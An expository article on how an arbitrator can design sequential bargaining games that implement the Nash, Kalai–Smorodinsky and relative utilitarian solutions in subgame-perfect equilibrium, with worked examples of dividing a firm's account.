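# Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions

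## The arbitrator's problem

Implementation theory is the part of game theory that deals with designing rules. A designer wants a group to reach a particular outcome but does not know its members well enough to pick it, so the designer writes the rules of a game that will lead them there if each plays in their own interest. In bargaining, the designer is an arbitrator, and the desired outcome is usually a settlement that meets some standard of fairness. The term "subgame-perfect" refers to the arbitrator's theory of how people will play, which assumes that they ignore threats nobody would carry out.

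Suppose two business partners are closing their firm and must divide the money in its account. One has debts falling due and would take a modest certain sum over a gamble for all of it. The other has savings and values an even chance of the whole account at exactly half of it. After ten years of working together, each knows this about the other, but the arbitrator, who met them this morning, does not. If the partners cannot agree, legal costs will use up the money and neither will get anything. Arbitration is a large business. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, cites figures from the American Arbitration Association, whose international division alone handled over ten thousand cases in 2022, with claims of close to $16 billion.

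Most ideas of a fair division depend on how much each partner values a share and how much each fears a gamble, and the arbitrator can observe neither. Asking the partners does not help much, because each gains from slanting the answer. The arbitrator can still decide who makes the first offer, what the other may do in reply and what happens after a refusal.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible outcomes, the parties' preferences, and a disagreement outcome, which results if they reach no agreement. The preferences have to cover lotteries, in which chance decides the result, as well as outcomes that are certain. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which founded the modern theory, gives the example of a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac.

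If a person's ranking of lotteries is consistent in a few basic ways (for example, it is transitive, and swapping one prospect inside a lottery for an equally good one doesn't affect the lottery's rank), it can be represented by numbers called utilities. The person prefers whichever prospect has the higher utility, and the utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

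*Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) normalizes utilities by giving disagreement a utility of 0 and each player's favourite outcome a utility of 1. An outcome has normalized utility 0.5 for someone if that person finds it exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of their favourite outcome, with disagreement otherwise. A guarantee is a promise of "your favourite outcome with probability p, and disagreement otherwise", so it is worth exactly p in normalized utility to anyone. The arbitrator can make this promise even to a stranger, because the recipient names the favourite outcome.

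The two partners must divide one unit of a good. Player 1, the partner with debts, gets a share x and has utility u1 = √x. Player 2 gets the rest and has utility u2 = 1 − x. Both get nothing if they disagree, so both utilities already run from 0 to 1. A quarter of the unit gives player 1 utility √(1/4) = 1/2, so player 1 is indifferent between a certain quarter and an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Player 2 is risk-neutral.

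Since x = u1², the utility pairs that the players can reach without waste satisfy u2 = 1 − u1². This curve is called the frontier, and along it neither player can gain without the other losing. Because the frontier bulges outwards, no efficient agreement in this example involves a lottery. For instance, tossing a coin for the whole unit yields the utility pair (0.5, 0.5), while giving player 1 a quarter for certain yields (0.5, 0.75), which is just as good for player 1 and better for player 2. Lotteries are still important in the arbitrator's rules.

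Miyagawa considers problems in which both players can gain from some agreement, disagreement is the worst outcome for each, and one player's favourite outcome leaves the other no better off than disagreement would. The frontier has no straight stretches, and no two outcomes are equally good for both players. These last two conditions rule out ties, so a solution picks a single outcome.

### Three solutions

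A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an outcome for every possible set of preferences. The best-known ones choose the outcome that maximizes some function W of the players' normalized utilities. One can think of W as the arbitrator's objective. Miyagawa allows any W that is continuous, rises when both utilities rise, and is quasi-concave, which means that a weighted average of two utility pairs never scores lower than both pairs.

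The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' utilities, W = u1 × u2. In the example, the product is √x · (1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/3. At that point, a small shift in the division raises one player's utility by the same percentage as it lowers the other's.

Nash derived the product from conditions on a fair bargain. No available outcome may be better for both players than the one chosen. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both players should get the same utility. And if the players would choose an outcome from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The proof rescales the utilities so that the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1), which changes nothing because the units are arbitrary. In the example, this means multiplying u1 by √3 and u2 by 3/2. No reachable pair of utilities can then add up to more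 than 2, since a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would push the product above 1. The reachable pairs therefore fit inside a larger set that is symmetric between the players and has the line u1 + u2 = 2 as its edge. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Removing the extra options must not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

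Nash also applied the rule to a barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. The gains are 12 on Bill's scale and 5 on Jack's. The two scales can't be compared, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition about discarded options with one about monotonicity, and showed that the resulting four axioms lead to a different unique solution. Roughly, monotonicity requires that if the options change so that player 2 could get more at every level of player 1's utility, player 2 should not get less. The resulting rule gives both players the same fraction of the best they could have hoped for, and so it maximizes the smaller of the two normalized utilities, W = min(u1, u2). In the example, the utilities are equal when √x = 1 − x, which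 makes both of them (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, and player 1's share about 0.382.

The relative utilitarian solution maximizes the sum, W = u1 + u2. It gives more of the good to whichever player gains more from it on the 0-to-1 scale, until the gains are equal. Miyagawa traces it to a 1982 paper by Cao, and Peitler has since axiomatized it. In the example, √x + 1 − x is highest at x = 1/4. This result depends on the normalization. Doubling all of player 1's utilities would not change the Nash solution, since every product would double too, but the sum would become 2√x + 1 − x, and player 1 would get the entire unit.

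| Solution | W | Player 1's share | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | u1 × u2 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | min(u1, u2) | about 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Relative utilitarian | u1 + u2 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Player 1 gets less than half under each of these rules. A small portion already gives player 1 most of the possible satisfaction, so a modest share looks generous on the normalized scale. Whether this is fair is debatable, but it gives player 1 a reason to hide their true preferences.

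### Why asking fails

Suppose the arbitrator announces that the Nash solution will apply and asks both partners for their utility functions. Player 2 answers truthfully. Player 1 falsely claims to be risk-neutral as well and reports u1 = x. The arbitrator then maximizes x(1 − x) and awards player 1 a half instead of a third. The same lie works against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which also yields an equal split when both reports are linear. Under the relative utilitarian solution, a linear report produces a tie among all divisions, but a nearly linear report of x to the power 0.9 raises player 1's share from 0.25 to about 0.35.

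*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) recounts earlier findings that, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Each player therefore wants to look less risk-averse. Under the Nash solution, each player's dominant strategy, meaning the one that is best whatever the other player does, is to report the least risk-averse utility function that the arbitrator will accept. If the arbitrator does not accept risk-loving utility functions, both players report linear utility, so an arbitrator trying to apply the Nash solution to their real preferences ends up dividing a single good equally, whatever those preferences are.

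With several goods, the players can also lie about which goods they like, and they no longer have a dominant strategy. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyses a game in which two people report utility functions for a bundle of commodities and a bargaining rule chooses the allocation from those reports. According to Kıbrıs's summary, the equilibria in linear reports lead to essentially the allocations that a competitive market would produce if each player started with half of everything. For two traders, Kıbrıs extends this result to other starting holdings and to every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The arbitrator's choice of solution therefore hardly matters in these equilibria.

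The arbitrator might instead ask each partner about the other. Player 2 knows player 1's preferences but gains by making player 1 look timid. If player 2 testifies that player 1's utility is the fourth root of x, player 1's Nash share falls to 1/5. The arbitrator then has one statement that implies a share of 1/2 and another that implies 1/5, and cannot tell that the true share is 1/3. The next section explains why no cleverer way of comparing simultaneous answers can implement the Nash solution or the other two solutions.

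### Rules that work without the facts

The way around this problem relies on the assumption that the players know each other's preferences, although the arbitrator does not. Nash had already assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". This is a strong assumption, and it suits long-standing partners, or a union and an employer who have negotiated many times, much better than it suits strangers. But it helps the arbitrator, because each player can recognize the other's exaggerations and respond to them if the rules make it profitable.

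The arbitrator writes a game form, or mechanism, which specifies who moves when, what each player may do at each move, and which outcome follows from each sequence of moves, all without reference to preferences. Adding the players' preferences turns the game form into a game. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, a survey of the field, treats this separation as central: the designer does not know the preferences, so the rules cannot depend on them, but they must work across a reasonably large class of cases. Serrano adds that somebody must enforce the result. For an arbitrator, this includes enforcing a disagreement that both players would prefer to undo.

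A very simple game form shows how one predicts play. Player 1 proposes a division of the unit. Player 2 accepts it, or rejects it and thereby causes disagreement. To find out what happens, start with the last move and work backwards, a method known as backward induction. Player 2, faced with any positive share, does better by accepting. Player 1 foresees this and asks for everything. Player 2 then gains nothing by refusing, and accepts. (If player 2 were to refuse a share of zero, player 1 would have no best proposal, since a smaller crumb would always beat a larger one. Only acceptance is consistent with equilibrium.)

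The game has other Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of plans from which neither player would want to depart alone. For example, if player 2 plans to reject anything below a half and player 1 believes this, player 1's best response is to offer a half. But player 2's plan is a bluff, because if player 1 did offer a tenth, player 2 would do better to accept it than to get nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such bluffs by requiring the players' plans to be best responses at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In a game with a fixed number of moves, backward induction finds these equilibria.

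In most game forms for bargaining, the players make repeated offers within a single negotiation over one division. Some designs allow a fixed few rounds of offers, refusals, and counteroffers, while others set no end. An open-ended negotiation has no last move from which to reason backwards, but subgame perfection still requires best responses at every point. These games differ from a "repeated game" in the usual sense of game theory, in which the same players play one game over and over, collect payoffs each time, and can punish each other for earlier actions.

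A game form fully implements a solution if, for every set of preferences in the class under study, the equilibrium outcomes of the game are exactly those that the solution prescribes. If the game also had equilibria with other outcomes, the players might settle on a wrong one. The simple propose-and-accept game form fully implements the solution "player 1 gets everything", because its only subgame-perfect outcome is player 1's favourite, whatever the preferences. An arbitrator who favours the Nash solution needs a game form that is just as reliable but whose outcome depends much more on the players' preferences. With player 2 as before, the same rules must give player 1 a share of 1/3 when player 1's utility is √x, 1/2 when it is x, and 1/5 when it is the fourth root of x, and the arbitrator does not know in advance which of these is true.

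## Why the moves must come in sequence

Since the partners know everything about each other, the arbitrator might ask each to report both utility functions in a sealed envelope. If the reports match, the arbitrator computes the Nash solution from them. If they differ, the arbitrator enforces disagreement. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, but matching lies can be too. If player 2 falsely reports that player 1's utility is √x, player 1 can either match the report and get a third or contradict it and get nothing.

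The same reasoning also supports false reports. If both players write that player 1 is risk-neutral, player 1 gets half. Player 2 would rather have two thirds, but gains nothing by being the only one to tell the truth. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, point out that every false report on which the players agree is an equilibrium of such a scheme, alongside the true one.

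The arbitrator could add moves that give a player a reason to break an agreement to lie. Eric Maskin worked out the limits of this approach in a paper that circulated from 1977 and was published in 1999.

### Maskin monotonicity

A solution is Maskin monotonic if a chosen outcome stays chosen whenever it does not fall in any player's ranking. More precisely, if preferences change but everything that each player liked no better than the chosen outcome, lotteries included, is still no better for that player, a monotonic solution must still pick that outcome.

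Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, give the short proof that every rule implemented in Nash equilibrium has this property. Suppose that a game form implements the rule and that some pair of plans is an equilibrium with outcome a. With player 2's plan fixed, player 1 cannot reach any outcome they prefer to a by switching plans, and the same holds for player 2. Now let the preferences change so that a only rises in each player's ranking. Neither player can reach anything better than a, so the same two plans are still an equilibrium with outcome a. Full implementation requires the rule to prescribe every equilibrium outcome, so it must prescribe a under the new preferences too.

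This proof does not depend on the timing of the moves. It holds whether the players move in turn or simultaneously, provided that a strategy is a complete set of instructions and that every Nash equilibrium counts, including those that rest on threats a player would not carry out.

The Nash solution fails the test in the running example. Player 2 is risk-neutral, values a share z at exactly z, and receives 2/3. Suppose that player 2 instead dreads ending up with less than that, and has the utility function

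h(z) = z for z of 2/3 or more, and h(z) = z − 0.75(2/3 − z)² for smaller z.

Player 2 still prefers more to less, so the ranking of certain shares is the same as before, but gambles have become less attractive. An even chance of the whole unit or 0.36 of it averages 0.68, so a risk-neutral player 2 prefers it to a certain 2/3. Under h the gamble is worth only about 0.645, so player 2 now prefers the certain 2/3. No gamble that player 2 ranked below the certain 2/3 now ranks above it, because h(z) is never above z. Player 1's preferences have not changed, so the division (1/3, 2/3) has risen in player 2's ranking and has not fallen in player 1's.

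Disagreement now gives player 2 a utility of h(0) = −1/3, so the Nash product must use h(z) + 1/3, which simplifies to 2z − 0.75z² for shares below 2/3. The arbitrator therefore maximizes √(1 − z) · (2z − 0.75z²). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3.75z² − 9z + 4 = 0, and the relevant root is (9 − √21)/7.5, or about 0.589. Player 2's share would fall from 0.667 to 0.589 because dread of a small share makes disagreement, which gives a share of zero, worse for player 2.

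The other two solutions react in the same way. If a risk-neutral player becomes at all risk-averse, that player values every certain share more relative to gambles, so the same h can be used to test all three solutions.

| Solution | Player 2's share when risk-neutral | Player 2's share with h |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.589 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.560 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.616 |

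Any game form with a Nash equilibrium that gives player 2 a share of 2/3 when player 2 is risk-neutral also has one that gives player 2 the same share when player 2 is cautious, so the arbitrator cannot remove the second equilibrium without also removing the first.

Moore and Repullo explain why monotonicity is more demanding than it looks. If a town should build a bridge, it should still build it when everyone comes to value the bridge more, but the town must also decide who pays. Suppose every household values the bridge at 1, and then one household's valuation rises to 100. A monotonic rule cannot charge that household more than before, because the old plan, including its charges, has not fallen in anyone's ranking. A rule that links payments to benefits is therefore not monotonic, and neither is a bargaining solution that responds to attitudes to risk.

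### Whole classes of solutions fail

Miyagawa proves that when two risk-averse players divide a good, no solution that maximizes a W of the kind described earlier is Maskin monotonic. The proof starts from any preferences and the division the solution picks, then changes each player's preferences in turn. The first change makes player 1 more averse to shares below the current one and leaves everything else the same. On the normalized scale, player 1's utility from the current division rises, because disagreement has become worse by comparison, and each further slice adds less than before. If the division stays the same, W must put more weight on player 1's gains at the new point than at the old one. If player 2's preferences are changed in the same way instead, and the division again stays the same, W must put more weight on player 2's gains at a point where player 2's utility has risen.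 A quasi-concave W cannot do both, so at least one of the changes moves the division.

Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, shows that no solution can be implemented in Nash equilibrium if it is efficient, treats the players symmetrically and gives one utility pair for each problem, and the players may have any increasing and continuous utility functions. This holds whether or not the solution maximizes anything.

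Rescaling utilities as in Nash's proof puts the Nash outcome at (1, 1) and all reachable pairs on or below the line u1 + u2 = 2. If both players valued larger shares more than they do, by just enough for the reachable pairs to fill the whole triangle under the line, efficiency and symmetry would force the solution to pick (1, 1), which is still the same division of the good. Going back to the true preferences lowers the value of the larger shares but not of that division, so the division can only rise in both players' rankings, and a monotonic solution must keep it. Every efficient, symmetric and monotonic solution therefore includes the Nash outcome. No such solution can pick only one outcome, because it would then be the Nash solution, which is not monotonic.

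The arbitrator can avoid the contradiction by settling for a set of acceptable outcomes. Vartiainen finds that the smallest set that works contains every efficient outcome that leaves neither player worse off than a coin toss for the whole good. For the two partners, player 1's share can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares lie inside this range and the relative utilitarian share is at its lower end, so an arbitrator limited to Nash equilibrium cannot choose among the three.

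These results depend on how little the arbitrator knows. If the arbitrator can rule out some preferences, there are fewer preference changes to guard against. In a separate article on dividing a surplus, Vartiainen (2006) shows that the Nash solution can be implemented in Nash equilibrium and that no other symmetric rule can.

There are also ways around monotonicity that do not involve taking turns. Maskin and Sjostrom describe one that relies on players avoiding dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. When an outcome rises in a player's ranking, the strategy that led to it stays a best response but can become dominated, and the unwanted equilibrium then disappears. Another is to accept the right outcome with probability close to one instead of with certainty. Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, shows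 that the Nash solution is implementable without a condition like monotonicity if some players have a slight preference for honesty. Haake and Trockel (2007) object to how the problem is set up, and recover monotonicity by defining the rule from the solution itself rather than from the particular outcomes it produces.

Taking turns has the advantage that it needs no taste for honesty and no tolerance for error.

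### Announce, challenge, choose

Moore and Repullo introduce the idea with an example of two agents who trade goods. Both have Cobb–Douglas preferences (C) or both have Leontief preferences (L). Under C, more of one good can make up for less of another. Under L, the goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The agents know which type they have. The designer does not, but wants the allocation f(C) under C and a different allocation, f(L), under L. Agent 1 prefers f(C) in both cases and so has a reason to claim C. A change from C to L can only raise f(C) in both agents' rankings, so no game form can implement the rule in Nash equilibrium.

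Their game has three stages:

1. Agent 1 announces L, which ends the game with f(L), or announces C.
2. After an announcement of C, agent 2 agrees, which ends the game with f(C), or challenges.
3. After a challenge, agent 1 chooses between two further allocations, x and y.

The designer picks x and y so that agent 1 prefers x to y if the truth is C, and y to x if it is L. Agent 2 prefers y to f(C) and f(C) to x. If the truth is L and agent 1 claims C, agent 2 therefore challenges, expecting y. Agent 1 foresees the challenge and prefers f(L) to y, so agent 1 announces L. If the truth is C, a challenge would lead to x, so agent 2 agrees and agent 1 can safely tell the truth.

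The same design works for the partners if the arbitrator knows that player 2 is either risk-neutral or cautious in the way h describes. Player 2 first says which. If player 2 says "cautious", the game ends and player 2 gets the Nash share for that type, 0.589. If player 2 says "risk-neutral", player 1 can agree or challenge. Agreeing gives player 2 a share of 2/3. If player 1 challenges, player 2 must choose between a certain half of the unit and a guarantee of 0.55.

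A risk-neutral player 2 takes the guarantee, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. Player 1 then gets nothing either way and would have done better to agree. A cautious player 2 takes the certain half, which is worth about 0.609 on that player's normalized scale. Player 1 then also gets half, for a utility of 0.707 instead of the 0.577 from agreeing. A cautious player 2 who claims to be risk-neutral can therefore expect a challenge and a share of 0.5, compared with 0.589 for admitting to caution.

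The game still has the equilibrium that Maskin's proof predicts. In it, a cautious player 2 claims to be risk-neutral and plans to take the guarantee if challenged. Player 1 expects player 2 to follow this plan and agrees, so player 2 gets 2/3. But this Nash equilibrium depends on player 2's threat to take a guarantee worth 0.55 when an alternative worth 0.609 is available. Subgame perfection rules out that threat, so only the honest outcome remains.

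The mechanism needs player 2 to choose last, and it needs the players not to believe empty threats. If player 2 had to commit to the final choice in a sealed envelope at the start, the bluff would work, because player 2 could not reconsider that choice later. If the players believed empty threats, letting player 2 choose last would not help the arbitrator.

When money is available, Moore and Repullo extend the design to any number of possible preferences. Each agent in turn announces a type, and the other may challenge by alleging a different one. The challenged agent then pays a large fine and chooses between two packages, one that the announced type would prefer and one that the alleged type would prefer. If the agent chooses the package the alleged type would prefer, the challenger receives the fine. Otherwise, the challenger pays a fine as well. If the fines are large enough, agents announce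 their true types and nobody challenges, so nobody pays a fine. This design can implement any decision rule. With more than two agents, it is enough for each agent's preferences to be known to one other person.

The fines must be larger than everything the players could gain from the decision. Two partners whose only asset is the bank account they are dividing may be unable to pay them. The design also assumes that the players are quite sure of each other's preferences, and small doubts can make it fail.

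### How far sequential games reach

Maskin monotonicity requires that when an outcome stops being the right one, some player must have come to prefer an alternative that they did not prefer to it before. This does not happen in the partners' three-stage game. The preference that reverses is between the guarantee and the certain half, and neither is the final result if both partners play well. The stages connect this reversal to the division that the arbitrator wants to remove.

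The economists Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen turned this observation into a general condition, which they called α, in a 1990 paper. Suppose a solution picks an outcome under some old preferences but not under some new ones. Condition α then requires a finite chain of outcomes that starts at that outcome, with one player assigned to each link. Under the old preferences, each player finds the outcome at the start of their link at least as good as the one at its end. Under the new preferences, the player at the last link strictly prefers the outcome at its end. No link may start at its player's favourite outcome under the new preferences, since that player would have no reason to move on. A more technical clause deals with chains that end at another player's favourite.

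In the partners' game, the chain runs from the division (1/3, 2/3) to the guarantee and then to the certain half. Player 1 prefers the division to the guarantee. Player 2 prefers the guarantee to the half when risk-neutral but has the opposite preference when cautious. With only one link, the condition on the chain reduces to Maskin monotonicity.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, explains why every implementable rule must satisfy the condition. If an equilibrium breaks down when preferences change, some player must now want to deviate from it. If the deviation leads to an outcome that was an equilibrium of the remaining game before the change and still is, that player's ranking of the two outcomes must have reversed. Otherwise, the equilibrium of the remaining game has also broken down, and the same argument applies to it. Because the game has finitely many stages,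 the argument must eventually reach a player whose ranking has reversed.

Miyagawa proves that every bargaining solution satisfies condition α in the class of problems described earlier. When preferences change, at least one player must rank some pair of lotteries differently. Mixing both lotteries with a large chance of disagreement does not affect how anyone ranks them against each other. The chain can then go from the chosen outcome to a small chance of one player's favourite outcome, which is worthless to the other player. It continues to the first diluted lottery, which the player with the favourite likes no better, and then to the second, where the ranking reverses.

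Every solution passes the necessary condition, but this does not show that every solution is implementable. Moore and Repullo give a sufficient condition for two players. It starts from chains like those above and requires a set of permitted outcomes that contains every outcome in them. Each player must always have a favourite in this set, the two players' favourites must never coincide, and no favourite may appear in any of the chains. There must also be a bad outcome that both players find worse than everything in the chains and no better than either player's favourite.

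When the players divide a good, disagreement can serve as the bad outcome. Miyagawa shows that the condition then holds for every solution in question that never gives one player everything. One can build the chains from lotteries that leave each player some chance of a positive amount, so the chains never include a player's favourite outcome, the whole good.

In other settings the condition fails for all of these solutions. Suppose two partners must choose a buyer for their firm, and any buyer could be one partner's favourite under some preferences. Whichever buyer the solution picks is then a possible favourite, which violates the requirement that favourites stay out of the chains. The general theorems do not settle whether a game form exists for such a problem, but Miyagawa's four-stage game shows that one does.

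According to Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, nobody has yet found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for subgame-perfect implementation with two players. Vartiainen found one for three or more players. Abreu and Sen had already shown that condition α suffices in that case if the rule also satisfies "no veto power", meaning it must pick any outcome that all players but one rank first. With two players, the rule would have to pick any outcome that either player ranks first, which makes it useless for bargaining.

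Vartiainen replaces no veto power with weaker requirements. A rule must pick an outcome that everyone ranks first among those the game can produce, and it must satisfy a limited form of no veto power. An example with three voters shows why condition α is not enough. Two voters like a and b equally and like nothing better, while the third ranks them as the bottom two. When the third voter's preference changes from a over b to b over a, and other options also change places, a points-based voting rule switches from a to another option, c. Only the third voter could have a reason to upset the equilibrium that leads to a, and the best this voter can achieve alone is b. The other two are content with b, so b becomes an equilibrium outcome and the game fails to implement the rule, which selects c.

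### Trouble with the general mechanisms

A theorem of this kind comes with a method for constructing a game form, but the method for two players seems hard to use in a real arbitration. In Moore and Repullo's version, both players begin by simultaneously announcing a complete set of preferences for both of them, an outcome that the solution prescribes for those preferences, and a whole number. If they name different outcomes, the arbitrator enforces the bad outcome. If they name the same outcome and both say zero, they get that outcome. If only one player names a positive number, that player may claim that the agreed account of the players' preferences is false and propose another. The game may then move along the chain for that pair of accounts, and at each link both players again name numbers or raise "flags". If both name positive numbers at the start, whoever names the higher one picks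 any permitted outcome.

Each partner would have to describe how both of them rank every possible lottery over the money. Miyagawa notes that such information is hard to communicate in practice. Maskin and Sjostrom make a similar point about Maskin's original design, which works for three or more players, and add that nobody intends these mechanisms to be realistic. The simultaneous moves are a further drawback. The short game of announcement and challenge is clear because only one person moves at a time, so each can work backwards from the end. When both move at once, they have to guess each other's move, and they may guess differently.

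The integer device, which is meant to remove unwanted equilibria, has drawn the most criticism. Suppose both players name positive integers. Whoever names the lower one would do better to go higher, and since there is no highest integer, no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. Theorists therefore rule the situation out as an outcome. But two real people would still do something, and the theory doesn't predict what. Maskin's design for three or more players limits the numbers and uses the remainder after division to pick the winner. With two players this would amount to matching pennies, which has an equilibrium only when both players choose at random.

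Matthew Jackson made the objection precise in 1992. Miyagawa reports that Jackson showed a solution may be implementable with integer devices but not by any reasonable game form. A proof that some mechanism exists is therefore weak evidence that an arbitrator could use one. The usual defence, which Vartiainen repeats, is that general results need abstract mechanisms because the same construction has to work for every rule that meets the conditions. Moore and Repullo say they offer their construction to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

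In an article on bargaining, Vartiainen calls the permissive results "slightly frustrating" for another reason. If a sufficiently complicated game can produce practically any bargaining solution, the existence of such a game does not support the Nash solution or any other. Restricting the arbitrator to simple games would make the results more informative as well as more useful. The three-stage game for the partners is simple, but it works only because the arbitrator already knew that player 2 was one of two types and could prepare the final choice in advance. An arbitrator who knows less needs moves that let the players' own proposals set up that choice.

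## What proposals and threats each do

Designers who do not know the players' preferences typically build their games from proposals and threats (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018, *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*). A proposal brings in information the designer lacks, because the proposer knows what both players want. A threat is a right to reject the proposal and receive a fallback outcome, which stops the proposer from taking everything. A game with only two moves can include both.

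### The proposer's equation

Player 1 proposes a division of the unit. Player 2 either accepts it, or rejects it and receives a guarantee of p, a number the arbitrator announces before play starts.

By backward induction, player 2 accepts any proposal worth more than p and rejects any worth less. Player 1 wants to avoid a rejection, because the guarantee then ends either in disagreement or with player 2 taking the whole unit, so player 1 gets nothing either way. Player 1's best proposal therefore gives player 2 exactly u2 = p and leaves player 1 the most the frontier allows at that level. As in the game without a guarantee, player 2 must accept when indifferent, or player 1 would have no best proposal.

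In the running example the frontier is u2 = 1 − u1², so player 1 ends up with u1 = √(1 − p). With p = 0.5, player 2 gets half the unit and player 1 keeps the other half, which is worth about 0.707 to player 1. Player 2 would reject an offer of 0.4 and accept an offer of 0.6, but the higher offer would leave player 1 with a utility of only 0.632.

A fair coin toss for the whole unit is also worth 0.5 to each player. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* notes that both players do better under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions than under this toss. With p = 0.5, player 1 keeps the entire gain from avoiding the toss. If player 2 made the proposal and player 1 held the guarantee, player 2 would keep that gain and get three quarters of the unit, leaving player 1 a quarter. These two divisions are the ends of the range that Vartiainen found for an arbitrator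 limited to Nash equilibrium.

If player 2 instead has the cautious preferences described by h, and the rules stay the same, player 2 finds a guaranteed share of about 0.39 as good as an even chance of the whole unit. Player 1 therefore offers that share and keeps about 0.61. The division changes because player 1 knows that player 2 dislikes risk, although the arbitrator still does not.

### Measuring utility with a probability

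On Miyagawa's 0-to-1 utility scale, the value of a guarantee equals its probability. Player 2's choice between a share and a guarantee of 0.5 therefore shows whether they value the share at more or less than 0.5. Player 2 does not have to describe a utility function and gains nothing by misrepresenting their preferences, because they receive whatever they choose.

The measurement doesn't depend on the units of utility. Doubling all of player 2's utilities doubles the value of both the proposal and the guarantee, so the choice between them stays the same. Guarantees are therefore of no use for solutions that depend on the scale of utility. The egalitarian solution, for example, gives both players equal gains in raw utility. With u1 = √x and u2 = 1 − x, it gives player 1 a share of about 0.382. Writing player 1's utility as 2√x reduces the share to about 0.172. Both formulas describe the same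 person, who would make the same choices in any game, so no game form can produce both results. Miyagawa leaves out the egalitarian solution for this reason, along with the unnormalized utilitarian solution and the equal-loss solution, under which both players fall short of their best outcome by the same amount of raw utility. Peitler points out that the unnormalized sum makes sense when utilities stand for willingness to pay. An arbitrator would then need to measure utilities in money.

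The two-move game also requires player 2's favourite outcome to be worthless to player 1. This holds when two people divide money, but often fails when they choose something to share. If the partners were picking an office, player 1 might quite like player 2's favourite, and a rejection would be a much weaker threat. Goel and Krishnaswamy report that almost all the games for bargaining solutions need this assumption; the exception is Howard's game for the Nash solution. A favourite outcome could also leave the other player worse off than disagreement would. Goel and Krishnaswamy's own game guards against this by requiring the other players to approve the outcome that the rejecting player names, and the arbitrator enforces disagreement if anyone refuses.

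### Who sets the guarantee

With p = 0, the two-move game is the propose-and-accept game described earlier, which economists call the ultimatum game, and player 1 takes the whole unit. With p = 1, player 2 can have the whole unit by rejecting, so player 1 can do no better than offer all of it. A suitable guarantee between these extremes produces any other efficient division.

| Guarantee for player 2 | Player 1's share | u1 | u2 | Result |
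|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ultimatum game |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 | Even split |
| 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.667 | Nash |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Relative utilitarian |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Player 2 takes everything |

A fixed guarantee would be enough if the arbitrator knew the right p, but the right p depends on player 1's preferences. For the Nash solution, it ranges from 1/2 to 4/5 across the three utility functions considered earlier for player 1. With a fixed p, player 1 offers a risk-neutral player 2 a share of exactly p in all three cases. The players therefore have to set p themselves, since only they know what it should be.

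Neither player can set the guarantees alone, because player 1 would choose 0 and player 2 would choose 1. Every design in this family makes the players set the guarantees themselves under rules that counter both temptations, for instance by having them bid. When refusing an offer risks ending the negotiation, the value of refusing comes from the offers that a player could still make or receive later. The proposer's equation holds there too. In the equilibrium that Manea (2016) derives for alternating offers in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, the proposer always offers exactly what the other player would get by refusing.

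Peitler interprets a player's announced guarantee as a claim about how good an outcome is for the person who receives it. Suppose player 1 proposes an equal split and claims that it is worth 0.6 to player 2. If player 2 can reject the split and receive a guarantee equal to the claim, player 2 will do so, because half the unit is worth only 0.5. If the claim is 0.5 or less, player 2 gains nothing by rejecting.

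The right to reject does not stop proposers from overstating their own utility. For example, player 1 could claim that an equal split is worth 1 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. Player 2 gains nothing by rejecting, and the claims add up to 1.5, although no division has a true sum above 1.25. Goel and Krishnaswamy show with three players that such unchecked claims can produce equilibria with the wrong outcome. In Peitler's game, proposers may also reject their own proposals and receive the utility they claimed for themselves. If player 1 had claimed 1, they would do this at the last move and take everything. Player 2 foresees this and rejects first, so player 1 gains nothing by exaggerating.

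### Are offers and guarantees natural?

Designers often recommend these games as simple and close to real negotiation. Miyagawa's players announce only numbers and outcomes, and Peitler's each announce one number about one outcome, whereas Moore and Repullo asked for entire utility functions. Echenique and Núñez call their game of offer and counteroffer "quite natural" and argue that real bargaining usually has a limited number of stages, as when the two chambers of a legislature settle their differences.

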